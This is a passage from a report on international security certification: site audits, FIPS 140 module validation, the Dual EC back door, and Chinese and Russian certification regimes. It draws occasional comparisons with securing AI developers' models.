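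Development networks must not have wireless connections. If they process sensitive information about the design, nobody may access them from outside, even over an encrypted connection. Staff should not have administrator rights on the machines they work with. Administrators should not be able to alter the logs of their own activity, and someone must check these logs for suspicious activity at least once a month. Such isolation is easier for a chip designer than for an AI company that runs its models on servers its customers reach over the internet.

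**Staff.** The company should check the background of employees, contractors and others who need access, as far as local law allows. Typical checks cover references, the authenticity of application documents and criminal records. Staff receive training every year and lose their access rights as soon as they no longer need them. Because local laws vary a great deal, two sites can satisfy the same rule with quite different background checks.

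The company has to protect parts of the product on the way between secure sites, so that the recipient can tell if someone has tampered with them. Typically, two people drive sealed boxes directly to the destination in a locked vehicle with satellite tracking and no other cargo. The seal numbers are unpredictable, and the recipient gets them separately. A chip that can already protect itself needs less security, as long as the recipient can establish where the shipment came from.

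People can learn as much from rejected chips as from good ones, so the company has to be able to trace rejected chips until they are destroyed, and nothing useful may remain. The document's examples include a rolling mill that cuts every edge of every chip three times while a camera records it, and re-etching masks to remove the pattern. An AI developer would have to take similar care with discarded disks and old copies of its weights.

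Evaluators turn the list into a checklist for their visit. A payment terminal contains ordinary parts from many factories, and for such devices ENISA requires visits only to the security-relevant sites. These are the sites where people develop the terminal, assemble it and load its first cryptographic keys, plus any others that a protection profile names.

### Reports that several countries use

European certification bodies also found a less formal way to avoid repeated visits. After an audit, the laboratory writes a site technical audit report (STAR) with the information another laboratory needs to use the results for its own product. According to TrustCB's *What happens to independent site certification with EUCC?*, the Dutch, French, German and Spanish bodies, all qualified for smart cards, accepted each other's reports for more than a decade. They did this under a working agreement,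 without official rules from SOG-IS.

The EUCC regulation does not define site certification either, and some manufacturers feared that the practice would end. TrustCB, a private certification company, says it talked to the main national schemes and that they will continue to accept the reports. It has a commercial interest in this message, because it sells a TrustCB site certification scheme of its own, which covers chip factories, software development offices and data centers, among other places. But the public bodies have also been active:

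- France published a procedure, ANSSI's *Certification Critères Communs de la sécurité offerte par les sites* (2025), in January 2025.
- Germany has rules for site certification in a document called AIS 47, with separate instructions for the laboratory's report, according to BSI.
- The EU has a common method for writing the shared reports since December 2025, set out in ENISA's *Star Methodology* (2025), along with a recommended template.

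The informal agreement may have worked partly because it required little of its participants. A certification body that found a foreign report too thin could ask for more information or send its own laboratory, without accusing another state of breaking an agreement. But manufacturers could not be certain that a body would accept a report they had paid for.

### A chip from three countries

Suppose the Swedish company designs its passport chip at home, has it made in Taiwan and has it packaged in Malaysia. It hires a French laboratory for the evaluation and wants the chip to resist attackers with high attack potential. In this invented case, two of the three sites already have some evidence to offer:

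| Site | Work | Existing evidence | What the French laboratory does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Design | None | Visits the site |
| Taiwan | Chip production | German site certificate, valid for another year | Checks its scope, date and assumed attacker |
| Malaysia | Packaging | Dutch audit report for another company's chip | Checks whether the report also fits this chip |

The laboratory makes one trip instead of three. If the company releases a second chip a few months later and uses the same sites in the same way, the laboratory may not need to travel.

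The laboratory still has to check whether the three sites fit together. Common Criteria calls this step splicing and describes it as "the most crucial point" of the process, because several secure sites do not automatically make a secure supply chain. Under the Taiwanese factory's documents, its responsibility might end when the customer collects the sealed boxes, while the Malaysian report begins at the plant's loading gate. Each site could then be secure with nobody responsible for the journey between them. The Swedish company would have to arrange secure transport and show the laboratory how it works.

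The site report and the chip's evaluation must also assume the same attack potential. If the Dutch report supports only resistance to moderate attack potential, it is not enough for this chip. The laboratory could re-examine the Malaysian plant, or the company could look for another one.

Reusing a site audit can spread a mistake, just as reusing a chip's certification can. If the German audit overlooked a dishonest foreman at the site in Taiwan, every product made at that site is at risk, including those of unrelated companies.

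### Who can get through the gate

Taiwan does not belong to the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, and neither the arrangement nor EU law gives foreign evaluators a right to enter a factory there. The factory admits them because it wants the Swedish company's business. The European requirements treat evaluators and certifiers as third-party users, like customers, and require them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. As visitors, they must also show official identification, and someone from the site stays with them the whole time.

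If the factory or its government refuses, the evaluators can only conclude that they lack the evidence, and the Swedish company may have to find another supplier. This risk gives a factory with foreign customers a good reason to cooperate, but it would put much less pressure on an AI developer that sells mainly in its own country.

The 2007 procedure suggests leaving each visit to a certification scheme near the site. In its example, Australia's scheme is responsible for a product made at sites around the world and relies on site certificates from other schemes, so its own evaluators don't have to visit every site. This helps only where there is a suitable scheme nearby. No member of the arrangement has one in Taiwan, so evaluators have to travel there from abroad.

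If nobody can travel, as was often the case in 2020 and 2021, a laboratory can study log files remotely and interview guards by video. This covers much of the work, because much of it concerns documents. Under the general methodology, however, evaluators should supplement documents with a visit for some requirements. On a video tour, evaluators see only what the person with the camera shows them, and they cannot try a side door that the tour leaves out.

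### What a visit can miss

The people at a site usually know when evaluators are coming. The European requirements make surprise visits difficult because a site must have a process for requesting and approving visits, so an evaluator who turned up unannounced should be sent away. ENISA also recommends that companies fill in a checklist to prepare for audits. Preparation is useful if it leads a company to repair a broken alarm, but employees can also wear their badges and lock their screens for two days and then return to their old habits.

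A visit also shows the site only as it is at that time. Staff leave, networks grow, and a manager may decide that having two people present for every job is too expensive. Records partly make up for this, because evaluators can use them to check who entered a room in the previous months, whether anyone reviewed the administrators' logs, and how quickly former employees lost their access. A year of consistent records is harder to invent than a building is to tidy up. But records cannot show how the site will be run in the future, and the Berlin certificate covered more than two years after the visit.

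The greatest weakness is probably that evaluators do not have to attack the site, although they must attack a chip when they evaluate one. Instead, the company states which attacker its measures can withstand, and the evaluators judge whether its explanation is convincing. ENISA instructs laboratories to examine policies, justifications and how the company has carried out its measures. It does not tell them to climb the fence, trick an employee into revealing a password or break into the development network. A site may therefore have a "high" rating for resistance without the kind of testing a chip undergoes.

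An evaluator inspecting a site can measure a steel plate and check whether a departed employee's badge still opens the door. It is much harder to tell from documents whether a skilled attacker could move from the office network to the design files, because such attacks often combine small mistakes that look harmless separately. Misuse by an insider with legitimate access is even harder to rule out. Requiring two people for sensitive work stops one dishonest employee but not two who cooperate, and a criminal record check will not identify someone whom a foreign intelligence service recruited last month.

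The European document gives an individual hacker and a criminal organization as examples of deliberate attackers, whereas RAND's higher Security Levels for AI developers are meant for attacks by states. A chip factory's measures would also help against a state, but a visit with a checklist is not good evidence that they would be enough. Better evidence would come from letting an experienced team try to steal a harmless file from the site, with only a few managers told in advance. The site would have to agree to this, and the team would learn a lot about how to rob it. A company might accept that from a laboratory it had chosen, but would probably be more reluctant if the team worked for a foreign government.

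## The joint US–Canadian program for cryptographic modules

The United States and Canada issue certificates for encryption jointly, so neither needs to recognize the other's. They announced the Cryptographic Module Validation Program on 17 July 1995, and NIST now runs it with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. The program covers cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that encrypt data, sign it or generate keys. A module can be a chip, a circuit board or a piece of software. In the Swedish company's firewall, it might be a small software library, and the program would examine only that library.

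According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025), before 1995 each government office had to assess encryption products itself, without standard requirements. Every office needed its own expertise, and makers had to support repeated assessments. Now commercial laboratories test the modules, and a single Validation Authority made up of the two countries' agencies reviews the reports and issues one certificate. Canadian reviewers work alongside American reviewers, so Canada does not need to send experts to learn how the Americans work. Under the manual, a report reviewed by only one country is a special case.

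The partners are not equal, though. FIPS 140, the standard behind the program, is a US Federal Information Processing Standard, and a US program accredits the laboratories. American agencies must use validated modules wherever they need cryptography, and under the manual, data encrypted by an unvalidated module counts as unencrypted. The Canadian Centre only recommends validated modules to Canadian departments.

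### What the certificate covers

The current version, FIPS 140-3, takes its requirements from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, but NIST substitutes its own list of approved cryptographic methods. The requirements fall into 11 areas, including self-tests, authentication and physical security. There are four levels, in outline:

- Level 1: The module uses approved methods and tests itself. It needs no special physical protection, so ordinary software can qualify.
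- Level 2: Tampering with a device leaves visible traces, and the module distinguishes between roles such as user and administrator.
- Level 3: The device resists tampering and erases its secret keys if someone opens it. It also identifies individual users.
- Level 4: The device detects attempts to break in from any direction, and protects itself against abnormal voltages and temperatures.

These levels are more like the old Orange Book ratings than like the Evaluation Assurance Levels of the Common Criteria, because a higher level mainly requires more protection rather than closer examination.

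808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) explains that a certificate at any level leaves out how the rest of the product uses the module, who may use the keys and how the buyer manages them. The article cites a sales engineer who said that over 90% of his company's customers for certified devices switch off the validated mode. This is one person's figure for one company, but it shows that a certificate can satisfy a purchasing rule without describing what the buyer runs. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP)* goes too far in telling buyers that a validated product "ensures the vendor implemented the product correctly".

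### From algorithm test to certificate

A software library for programs in the Go language received a Level 1 certificate in November 2026. Geomys, a company that maintains cryptographic software for Go, reported on its progress earlier in the year. The library had to pass four stages:

1. **Algorithms.** An automated NIST system sends the module test inputs and compares its outputs with the expected answers. The Go library's algorithm certificate has 3,366 rows, because it covers many methods in many operating environments.
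2. **Randomness.** The source of the random data used to make keys needs a separate certificate. Geomys had finished all its algorithm and functional tests but could not submit the library until this certificate arrived.
3. **The module.** The laboratory works through the standard's requirements. For each one, the test method specifies what the maker must document and what the tester must do.
4. **Government review.** Officials read the laboratory's report, send back comments and, once they are satisfied, issue the certificate.

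The maker chooses and pays the laboratory, as under the Common Criteria, but the detailed test method leaves the laboratory less room to be lenient. The Go library's certificate is valid until 12 November 2031, according to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016). It carries a warning that the program gives no assurance about the strength of keys that users load from outside the module.

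### Why the Common Criteria did not replace FIPS 140

NIST published a second version of FIPS 140 in 2001 and later a third, although Route Fifty had told its readers in 1998 to "say goodbye" to FIPS 140-1.

Both systems probably survived because they serve different purposes. Makers choose what to claim under the Common Criteria, while FIPS 140 sets requirements that a module must meet. FIPS 140 is more direct for an agency that only wants to know whether a product encrypts data with an approved method. The obligation on American agencies also created demand for FIPS 140 validation that did not depend on the success of the Common Criteria.

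Governments are also reluctant to let others choose their cryptography, as Germany's reservation on algorithms shows. To merge FIPS 140 into the Common Criteria, the United States would have had to agree on approved methods with every other member or let each member keep its own list. Separate lists would have defeated much of the purpose of merging. In the joint program, the United States has to agree only with Canada.

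### A new standard and a long queue

The program began validating modules against FIPS 140-3 in September 2020. In June 2022 NIST acknowledged a significant backlog, and by February 2024 only 19 modules had completed validation, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue* (2024).

The program then offered interim validation for modules submitted before 1 January 2024. These certificates lasted two years instead of five and offered less assurance because reviewers examined the reports less rigorously, as the laboratory operator atsec explained in *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* (2024). Normal reviews were to resume in 2025. The two governments therefore shortened the queue partly by checking less, but they disclosed this, and the shorter validity limited how long buyers would rely on the weaker review.

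*FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates moved to a historical list on 21 September 2026. Agencies should no longer include modules on this list in new purchases, although the move did not make any module less secure. An agency that already uses a listed module has to decide whether the risk of keeping it is acceptable.

The queue is now moving faster. In early September 2026, 201 modules were with the government reviewers, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 Modules In Process*. By 20 November, NIST's *Modules In Process List* had 183. Of the 173 it named, only 13 were still waiting for a review to begin. Nine of these had joined in the previous four weeks. The other four, all SK hynix storage drives, had been waiting 11 to 15 months, but reviewers do not start until the laboratory has paid a fee, so the delay may not be the government's fault.

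Individual waits remain long:

| Module | Period on the list | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL FIPS Provider | September 2021 to September 2024 | At least 1,094 |
| Intel network component | June 2025 to May 2026 | At least 341 |
| SafeLogic's CryptoComply | From 19 May 2026, still there on 20 November | 185 so far |

The first two figures come from sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for each module. The OpenSSL entry probably combines more than one submission, so it may be that no single version waited three years. Intel's component spent 250 days waiting for its review to start. SafeLogic announced its submission date in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* (Archer, 2026). These periods exclude the time a module spends at the laboratory. *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* (sec-certs, 2026) lists another 233 modules under test at that stage in June 2026.

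Waiting for validation can make users less secure. In April 2025, OpenSSL, a cryptographic library that many other products contain, added methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The certificate followed about 19 months later, in November 2026 (Hurst, 2026, *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*). Meanwhile, users without a validation requirement could protect their data with the new methods. By December 2026, only 23 of the 854 FIPS 140-3 records that Hurst had collected covered either of the two main methods. Even after a library has its certificate, the maker of each product that uses it has to adopt and test the new version, and customers without the source code have to wait for the maker to do so.

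NIST wants to automate more of the work. It already tests algorithms automatically, and a white paper by Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026) describes a project to make module validation faster and more efficient. The white paper's contributors include employees of atsec, Cisco and Amazon's cloud business. They know where delays occur, but their employers benefit from quicker certificates. Automation will probably help least with the parts that need expert judgment, because software can compare an output with the right answer much more easily than it can judge whether a design document is convincing.

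### When a fix outruns the certificate

Patching causes the same problem as under the Common Criteria, because a FIPS 140 certificate specifies an exact version of a module. Under a strict reading of the manual, an American agency that patched a firewall to make it safer would have to treat the firewall's traffic as unencrypted.

NIST does not want agencies to draw that conclusion. In *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016, last updated December 2026), it strongly recommends installing security patches first and having the new version validated quickly afterward. It leaves the decision to each organization because it knows too little about the risks each one faces. An expedited procedure exists for fixes to publicly listed vulnerabilities. Under FIPS 140-2, the program waived its fee for such fixes, but a maker that changed more than 30% of the security-relevant parts had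 to start a new validation, according to atsec's *Zen or the Art of FIPS Certificate Maintenance*.

OpenSSL's *CVEs and the FIPS provider* suggests how often this problem arises. After releasing version 3.1.2 of its validated module, OpenSSL listed 69 vulnerabilities in its software. Only six were in the module, and one of those affected only a newer version. Users could therefore install most fixes without changing the certified code.

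The exceptions can be serious. In one flaw, the time the module took to make a signature revealed information about secret keys, the same general kind of weakness as in Infineon's chips. Version 3.1.2 still has the flaw, though its certificate remains valid until March 2030. OpenSSL advises users of that version not to make such signatures where an attacker could be running programs in the same data center, which may be hard for someone who rents computers in a shared data center. OpenSSL had no certificate for a repaired version until November 2026.

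FedRAMP, the US program that approves cloud services for federal agencies, has gone further than NIST. FedRAMP (2025) generally prefers a patched module without a certificate to a certified one with known flaws. A cloud company may use the latest patches to a validated module (its "update stream"), whether or not they have been validated, as long as there is evidence that each major new version goes to the validation program within six months.

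FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026) requires services in the strictest class to use validated modules or their update streams, recommends this for the next class, and makes it optional for the two lowest. New algorithms do not count as part of an update stream until the program has validated them. Accepting update streams resembles the EUCC's approach of certifying a maker's patching procedure, except that FedRAMP does not examine the procedure and relies instead on the module's earlier validation and a promise to return for another.

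### The Dual EC case

Encryption requires random numbers that an attacker cannot guess. In 2006 NIST included Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC), a method for producing such numbers, in an approved standard. Cryptographers soon realized that whoever had chosen two of its constants might be able to predict its output.

The constants are two points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying such a point by a number gives another point, and it is practically impossible to work back from the two points to the number. The generator keeps a secret number *s*. At each step it does two things, slightly simplified here:

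1. It calculates *sP* and uses the horizontal coordinate of the result as its new secret number, *t*.
2. It calculates *tQ* and releases the horizontal coordinate of that point, without the first 16 bits.

Suppose someone knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. That person sees one output, tries all 65,536 possible values of the missing bits and so finds a short list of candidates for the point *tQ*. Multiplying the right candidate by *d* gives

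*d*(*tQ*) = *t*(*dQ*) = *tP*.

The horizontal coordinate of *tP* is the generator's next secret number. A little more output shows which candidate was right, and from then on the person can predict every number the generator produces, including those used for new keys. Someone who picked *Q* and *d* first and calculated *P* from them would know *d*, while someone who picked both points at random would not. Outsiders cannot tell from the points which happened.

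NIST and the NSA wrote the standard together, and the NSA supplied Dual EC, according to a NIST cryptographer, Kelsey (2014), in *NIST VCAT Report and Dual EC DRBG*. A 2005 patent application had already described how a back door in Dual EC could work, and in 2007 two Microsoft cryptographers, Shumow and Ferguson, publicly warned that it might contain one. Dual EC stayed in the standard, and NIST's records showed it in dozens of commercial cryptographic libraries. *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013) notes that the security company RSA had made it the default in its BSAFE software, so developers used it unless they changed the setting.

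In September 2013 the *New York Times* reported that classified memos leaked by Edward Snowden indicated that the NSA had become the sole editor of the standard, and that the standard contained a back door for the agency. This is strong evidence of intent, but the claim that the NSA knows *d* remains an inference, because nobody has published the number. Richard George, a retired NSA cryptographer, denied the accusation in Physics World's *Standards lab overlooked spy agency's cryptography back door, say scientists*, saying that the points were random and that nobody knew the relationship between them. However, he was partly repeating what others had told him about how the agency generated them. The leaked memos and the NSA's insistence on an awkward method make a deliberate back door the more likely explanation.

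The validation program could not have protected users from a back door in the standard, because laboratories check whether a module follows the standard. A module that implemented the compromised method correctly would pass. To get a certificate, makers also had to use the published points instead of their own. The danger was limited to products that used Dual EC, since the standard also offered other methods.

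### NIST's response

In response to the 2013 reports, NIST said it "would not deliberately weaken a cryptographic standard" (quoted in an archived article, *Dual EC DRBG*). It also strongly advised against using Dual EC DRBG and reopened three publications for public review (Route Fifty, *Suspect NIST crypto standard long thought to have a back door*, 2013). NIST released a draft without Dual EC in April 2014 and the final revision in June 2015 (Project Bullrun, *Dual EC DRBG*), about eight years after Shumow and Ferguson's warning.

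NIST also asked outside experts to examine how it had made the decision. They found that NIST lacked expertise in some areas of cryptography and trusted the NSA too much, according to Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find*. Kelsey accepted that there had been many reasons to reject or change the method. Physics World quotes an admission that the people responsible asked whether the algorithm had a back door, when they should have asked whether it could have one. That question would have been much easier to answer, because it required only mathematics and no knowledge of the NSA's intentions.

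The advisers wanted NIST to hire more technical staff and involve outside cryptographers more closely. According to Kelsey's (2015) summary of their report, they also said that NIST could seek the NSA's advice but had to be able to assess and reject it.

### Partners with different aims

The NSA was not a partner in the validation program, but it belonged to the same government as the US partner. A joint program removes disagreement over whether a particular certificate is good enough, because both countries decide together, but it does not give them the same interests. A government that buys encryption for its own ministries may also have an intelligence agency that wants to read other people's messages and would benefit from a weakness that only it could exploit.

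Recognition does not automatically prevent this either, since several states can adopt the same flawed standard. But a state with its own evaluators and list of approved methods can exclude a suspicious one. Germany's reservation on cryptography gives it this option, though it makes recognition less convenient for manufacturers. Canada could in principle have refused to approve Dual EC. However, the Canadian Centre belongs to the Communications Security Establishment, an intelligence agency that works closely with the NSA, so Canada may have had less reason to worry than a country outside that relationship. A foreign ministry that buys products with FIPS certificates has no say in the standard.

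Public standards provide some protection even without a vote. Shumow and Ferguson could find the problem because NIST had published the method, although NIST did not act on their warning. The damage to NIST's reputation was not permanent. Kostyuk and Landau (2022) describe it as still a successful international supplier of strong cryptography. In November 2026, NIST's queue included modules from two Chinese companies, Alibaba Cloud and Hikvision, even though China has many reasons to distrust the NSA.

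## Why China and Russia certify outside the arrangement

China's national standard GB/T 18336 reproduces ISO/IEC 15408, and its current edition is identical to the 2022 international edition, according to Code of China, which sells translations of Chinese standards. The current Chinese edition took effect on 1 November 2024, about six months after publication (the State Administration for Market Regulation's *GB/T 18336.3-2024* (2024)). China has also adopted the evaluation methodology as a national standard, as atsec's *Update on the IT security standards in China* explains. Russia adopted its own version of the Common Criteria, GOST R ISO/IEC 15408, in 2002.

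Yet neither China nor Russia belongs to the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement. No member plans to accept a Chinese certificate, and the Swedish company's certificate does not exempt it from testing in China or Russia. Adopting the standard's text could not have changed this, because the standard leaves each state responsible for its own certification scheme and the competence of its evaluators.

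### China's compulsory certificates

In August 2007 China's Certification and Accreditation Administration (CNCA) notified the World Trade Organization that it planned to make testing and certification compulsory for 13 kinds of security product, including firewalls, secure routers, secure databases, smart card operating systems and anti-spam software. Under this plan, the Swedish company would have needed a Chinese certificate even to sell its firewall to a private bank in Shanghai.

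American trade officials argued against the plan in meetings in Beijing in May 2008. A leaked cable describes the meetings but gives only the American account (US Embassy Beijing, 2008). Timothy Wineland, the leading American official, said that no country required security certification for ordinary commercial products. He cited American estimates that such testing took 4 to 24 months and cost $80,000 to $350,000. When he asked whether companies would have to hand over source code, Liu Weijun of CNCA replied that they would above a certain assurance level, as under the Common Criteria.

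Liu had a point, since Common Criteria evaluators study source code from EAL4 upward. But a company that wants an EAL4 certificate can hire a laboratory in any issuing country, so it has some choice about who reads its code. Under the Chinese plan, companies could use only Chinese laboratories, and American trade associations complained that all of them were affiliated with the government. The associations also objected to the requirements for individual products. These came from Chinese standards that foreign companies could not help write, and some seemed out of date.

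The State Encryption Management Commission regulated encryption separately. Its director, Qiang Zhijun, told Wineland that secure databases, operating systems, routers and smart card operating systems would need a source-code review in four dedicated laboratories, on top of CNCA's tests. Companies could use foreign encryption methods if these passed. She added that the 13 product types were only "the first batch".

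Wineland suggested that the two countries might later discuss the role of the recognition arrangement. Liu answered that China's requirements already drew on the Common Criteria in many ways, which left open whether China would ever accept a foreign certificate. In July CNCA's head, Sun Dawei, told another American delegation that one aim was a single set of standards, one certification and one mark, according to US Embassy Beijing's *China Not Yielding On Certification Scheme* (2008). He said a unified system would reduce duplicate testing. Manufacturers had wanted the same reduction from mutual recognition, but Sun was offering it only within China.

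Beijing partly gave way in April 2009, postponing the rules for a year, and CNCA confirmed to the law firm Pinsent Masons that they would apply only to products supplied to the government. The United States and the EU were still objecting days before the new deadline of 1 May 2010. McDonald (2010), in *US, Europe press China to drop tech security rule*, reported that suppliers would have to disclose encryption codes and other trade secrets to a government panel. Trade groups pointed out that such panels included employees of Chinese competitors.

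China widened the scope again in June 2017, when its Cybersecurity Law began requiring critical network equipment, such as routers, and specialized security products, such as firewalls, to pass certification or testing by an approved body before being sold there. The law also covers sales to private buyers, so it restored much of what China had given up in 2009. An amendment in force since January 2026 added penalties for selling these products without the required check.

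Chinese companies have gained some of the simplicity that Sun promised. Until mid-2023, makers of security products also needed a sales license from the Ministry of Public Security, which no longer issues it. The state certification center CCRC issues certificates under the law. Another state body, the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, evaluates products against GB/T 18336 and grants its own assurance levels.

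Officials also keep adding standards for particular products. SESEC's *Published National Standards Under TC260 as of Apr 2026* (2026), a list from a European office that follows Chinese standardization, includes a 2025 standard for programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run machines in factories and power plants. It classes them as critical network devices. The "T" in a number such as GB/T 18336 means the standard is recommended, but a law or certification rule can make it mandatory.

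For the most sensitive customers, a certificate may not help a foreign company. China grades information systems from level one to level five under its Multi-Level Protection Scheme. According to the trade policy institute ECIPE, systems at level three or above may use only products from Chinese companies, with Chinese intellectual property in the key components, and suppliers must disclose source code and encryption keys. ECIPE catalogs trade barriers, so it describes the strict reading of the rules, and enforcement may be looser. Where officials do apply the ban, the Swedish firewall would be excluded because its maker is foreign, even if its evaluation were perfect. Mutual recognition would not help, since it only saves a company from repeating a test.

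### Source code and the Russian market

Russia divides security certification between two agencies. The Federal Service for Technical and Export Control (FSTEC), a defense agency, certifies most security products. The Federal Security Service (FSB), the country's main domestic intelligence agency, is responsible for encryption. Under a 2020 order, FSTEC grades products on six trust levels, based on how the maker developed the product and how thoroughly a laboratory checked it. The levels resemble the Evaluation Assurance Levels, except that six is the lowest. Systems that hold state secrets need products from the top three levels.

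To get Russian approval, a company might have to show its source code to a laboratory that worked for one of these agencies. Officially, the reviewers were looking for back doors that foreign spies might have hidden. FSTEC's records show 13 such reviews of Western products between 1996 and 2013, and 28 in the three years before June 2017, according to Reuters' *More Tech Giants Are Bowing to Russian Demands for Security Secrets* (2017). That is roughly a thirteenfold increase in the annual rate. American officials and company executives said the increase began when relations collapsed after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

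Companies that refused risked indefinite delay or rejection. Reuters described how six of them responded:

| Company | Response | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Agreed | Facilities under IBM's control; the testing company had its origins in an institute of the Russian Defense Ministry |
| SAP | Agreed | A secure SAP facility in Germany |
| McAfee | Agreed | Certified laboratories on its own premises in the United States |
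| Hewlett Packard Enterprise | Agreed | Review by Echelon, a Moscow testing company |
| Cisco | Agreed | Checked its code beforehand for weaknesses that a review might expose |
| Symantec | Stopped in 2016 | Gave up approval for some business products and did little trade in Russia |

Symantec objected to the laboratory rather than to source-code review in general. Its spokeswoman said that Echelon "didn't meet our bar" for independence. Echelon's chief executive replied that his company was private and independent, though he acknowledged business ties with the Russian military and law enforcement. The Defense Ministry had given Echelon medals for protecting state secrets, but he called the medals generic and insignificant.

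The companies that agreed relied on "clean rooms", where reviewers can read code but not copy or change it. This protects trade secrets fairly well but does less against espionage, because a reviewer who notices a serious flaw only has to remember it, and the flaw would probably exist in every copy of the product worldwide. None of the current and former American officials who spoke to Reuters could point to a hack that the reviews had made possible, and Symantec did not believe that Russia had tried to hack into its products. The lack of examples is only mildly reassuring, because a successful hack would be hard to trace to a review.

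American officials were uneasy that the FSB both approved products and, by their account, took part in attacks on American targets. The FSB denied the attacks. The United States combines the two roles in a similar way, since an office of the NSA runs its Common Criteria scheme. Under the arrangement, the Swedish company can have its source code evaluated at home and use that certificate, at least up to EAL2, to sell in the other member countries without showing the code to the NSA. A company selling in countries outside the arrangement may have to show its code to each government.

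Manufacturers cared more about access to the Russian market than about keeping their distance from the FSB. Reuters reported in *Tech Giants Have Been Lobbying to Soften a Ban on Working With Russian Spies* (2017) that technology companies were quietly lobbying Washington in January 2017 to soften a ban on dealing with the agency, while American officials were investigating its alleged role in election hacking.

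That market has since largely closed. A presidential decree signed in May 2022 has, since January 2025, barred Russian state bodies and operators of critical infrastructure from using security products from countries that Russia calls unfriendly, including the United States and all EU members. The Swedish company could show FSTEC all of its code and still be unable to sell its firewall to a Russian ministry.

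### Does recognition follow alliances?

*The Common Criteria Meets Realpolitik* (Kallberg, 2012) analyzes the arrangement in terms of trust, alliances and potential betrayal. It lists the militarization of cyberspace as one obstacle to the Common Criteria becoming a global standard. If recognition depends on alliances, that would largely explain why China and Russia are outside the arrangement.

The early membership fits this argument well. The current list of the Common Criteria Project fits it less well:

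| | Members | In NATO at the time |
|---|---|---|
| October 1998 | 5 | 5 |
| May 2000 | 13 | 10 |
| August 2026 | 36 | 19 |

Some of the newer members are on very bad terms with each other. India and Pakistan both belong, although they fought as recently as May 2025. Pakistan also does not recognize Israel, another member. Pakistan's representative is its Ministry of Defence, according to the Common Criteria portal, so its defence officials are directly involved. Turkey does not recognize the government of Cyprus. Admission requires unanimous consent, so Turkey could have kept Cyprus out in 2025, but it evidently did not.

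However, Pakistan, Israel and Cyprus accept certificates but do not issue them. Other members don't have to rely on their evaluators, so their membership is a weak test of the argument. The 18 issuing members are a better test. Eleven belong to NATO, and Australia, Japan and South Korea have defense treaties with the United States. The other four are India, Malaysia, Qatar and Singapore.

India is the hardest case for Kallberg's argument because it joined the arrangement and helps run it, though it has no military alliance with the founding members and has long bought Russian weapons. It has issued certificates since September 2013 and chairs the Common Criteria Development Board, which maintains the standard, from 2026 to 2028, according to Asianet Newsable's *India to chair Common Criteria Development Board from 2026 to 2028*.

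Alliances and other close ties better explain how much members recognize. A year after India began issuing certificates, the members cut general recognition to EAL2. Only a small group of European states kept recognizing each other's deeper evaluations, and even that group was not simply a military alliance, since Sweden and Finland were still outside NATO when the group adopted its current terms in 2010. Members apparently do not have to be friends, but no major rival of the founding states has joined, so it is still untested whether the arrangement could include one of the states its founders most fear.

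### A Chinese chip with a Norwegian certificate

Chinese companies can get products certified under the arrangement even though China is not a member. On 10 February 2017 Norway's certification body, SERTIT, certified a family of smart card chips made by Datang Microelectronics of Beijing. The Dutch laboratory Brightsight had evaluated them under a Norwegian license. According to sec-certs, Datang was the sponsor, so it presumably paid for the work.

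The evaluation was demanding. The certificate was at EAL5, with added requirements for resistance to attackers with high attack potential and for the stricter version of development security. According to the certification report (SERTIT, 2017), the evaluators reviewed the design and code of the cryptographic library, considered the attacks in the European smart card catalogue, and then carried out practical attacks on the chip. The security requirements came from a protection profile with a German registration number.

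Development security mattered to Datang's customers because a card maker sends its own software to Datang, which builds it into the chip's permanent memory and ships the chip back. A customer in Europe would therefore depend on the honesty of Datang's staff as well as on the chip's design.

Other states had agreed to recognize only part of this work. Norway had not qualified for smart cards, so the European agreement covered the certificate up to EAL4 and the worldwide arrangement only up to EAL2. Datang held the certificate for five years, until it expired in February 2022. During that time, dozens of governments planned to recognize it at least in part, although China had promised nothing in return.

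Like Cisco and IBM in Russia, Datang had to show code to foreign evaluators to win customers. But Datang could choose among the laboratories and certification bodies of many countries. If it had distrusted the Dutch or the Norwegians, it could have gone to Japan or France.

EMVCo, the payment card industry's private standards body, confirmed the security evaluation of Datang's development site in Beijing in its *Development / Production Site Attestation Letter* (2024), which lists Applus+ as the laboratory. A European testing company could therefore assess a Chinese chip designer's premises without a recognition agreement between governments. Proposals for US–Chinese verification of AI agreements would also need this kind of access.

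Applus+ also has a laboratory in Shanghai, where customers can have their products examined before the official evaluation in Spain (Applus+ Laboratories' *Shanghai IT laboratory receives ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation*). Much of the expertise can therefore move to China, but the formal evaluation has to happen under a government that other members recognize.

These examples concern bank cards and similar commercial products. Datang wanted foreign customers, and the Chinese government evidently saw no reason to stop it. If a government regards a product as a strategic secret, the maker is unlikely to want foreign customers, and the government would probably see a reason to stop it.

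### Why they stayed out

It is unclear whether China or Russia ever applied to join, since a failed application might leave no public record. Explanations for their absence therefore rely mostly on how the two states behaved elsewhere.

Industrial policy is the best-supported explanation for China. McDonald reported that Beijing described its certification rules as a way to develop Chinese industry. The president of a state-sanctioned business group told state media in 2008 that the rules would shield Chinese suppliers from foreign rivals, which then held 70% of the market. Membership would have worked against this aim even after Beijing narrowed the rules to government purchases, because members are expected to accept foreign certificates for ordinary government offices, and China wanted its own tests there too.

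But a state can pursue such a policy and still be a member. Interference Technology reported that India, a member, required domestic testing of telecommunications equipment it considered a security concern, and that the US trade representative's office urged it to accept results from accredited laboratories abroad. The arrangement is not binding, so China could also have joined and made exceptions. Its leaders may have thought this would bring constant complaints for little benefit.

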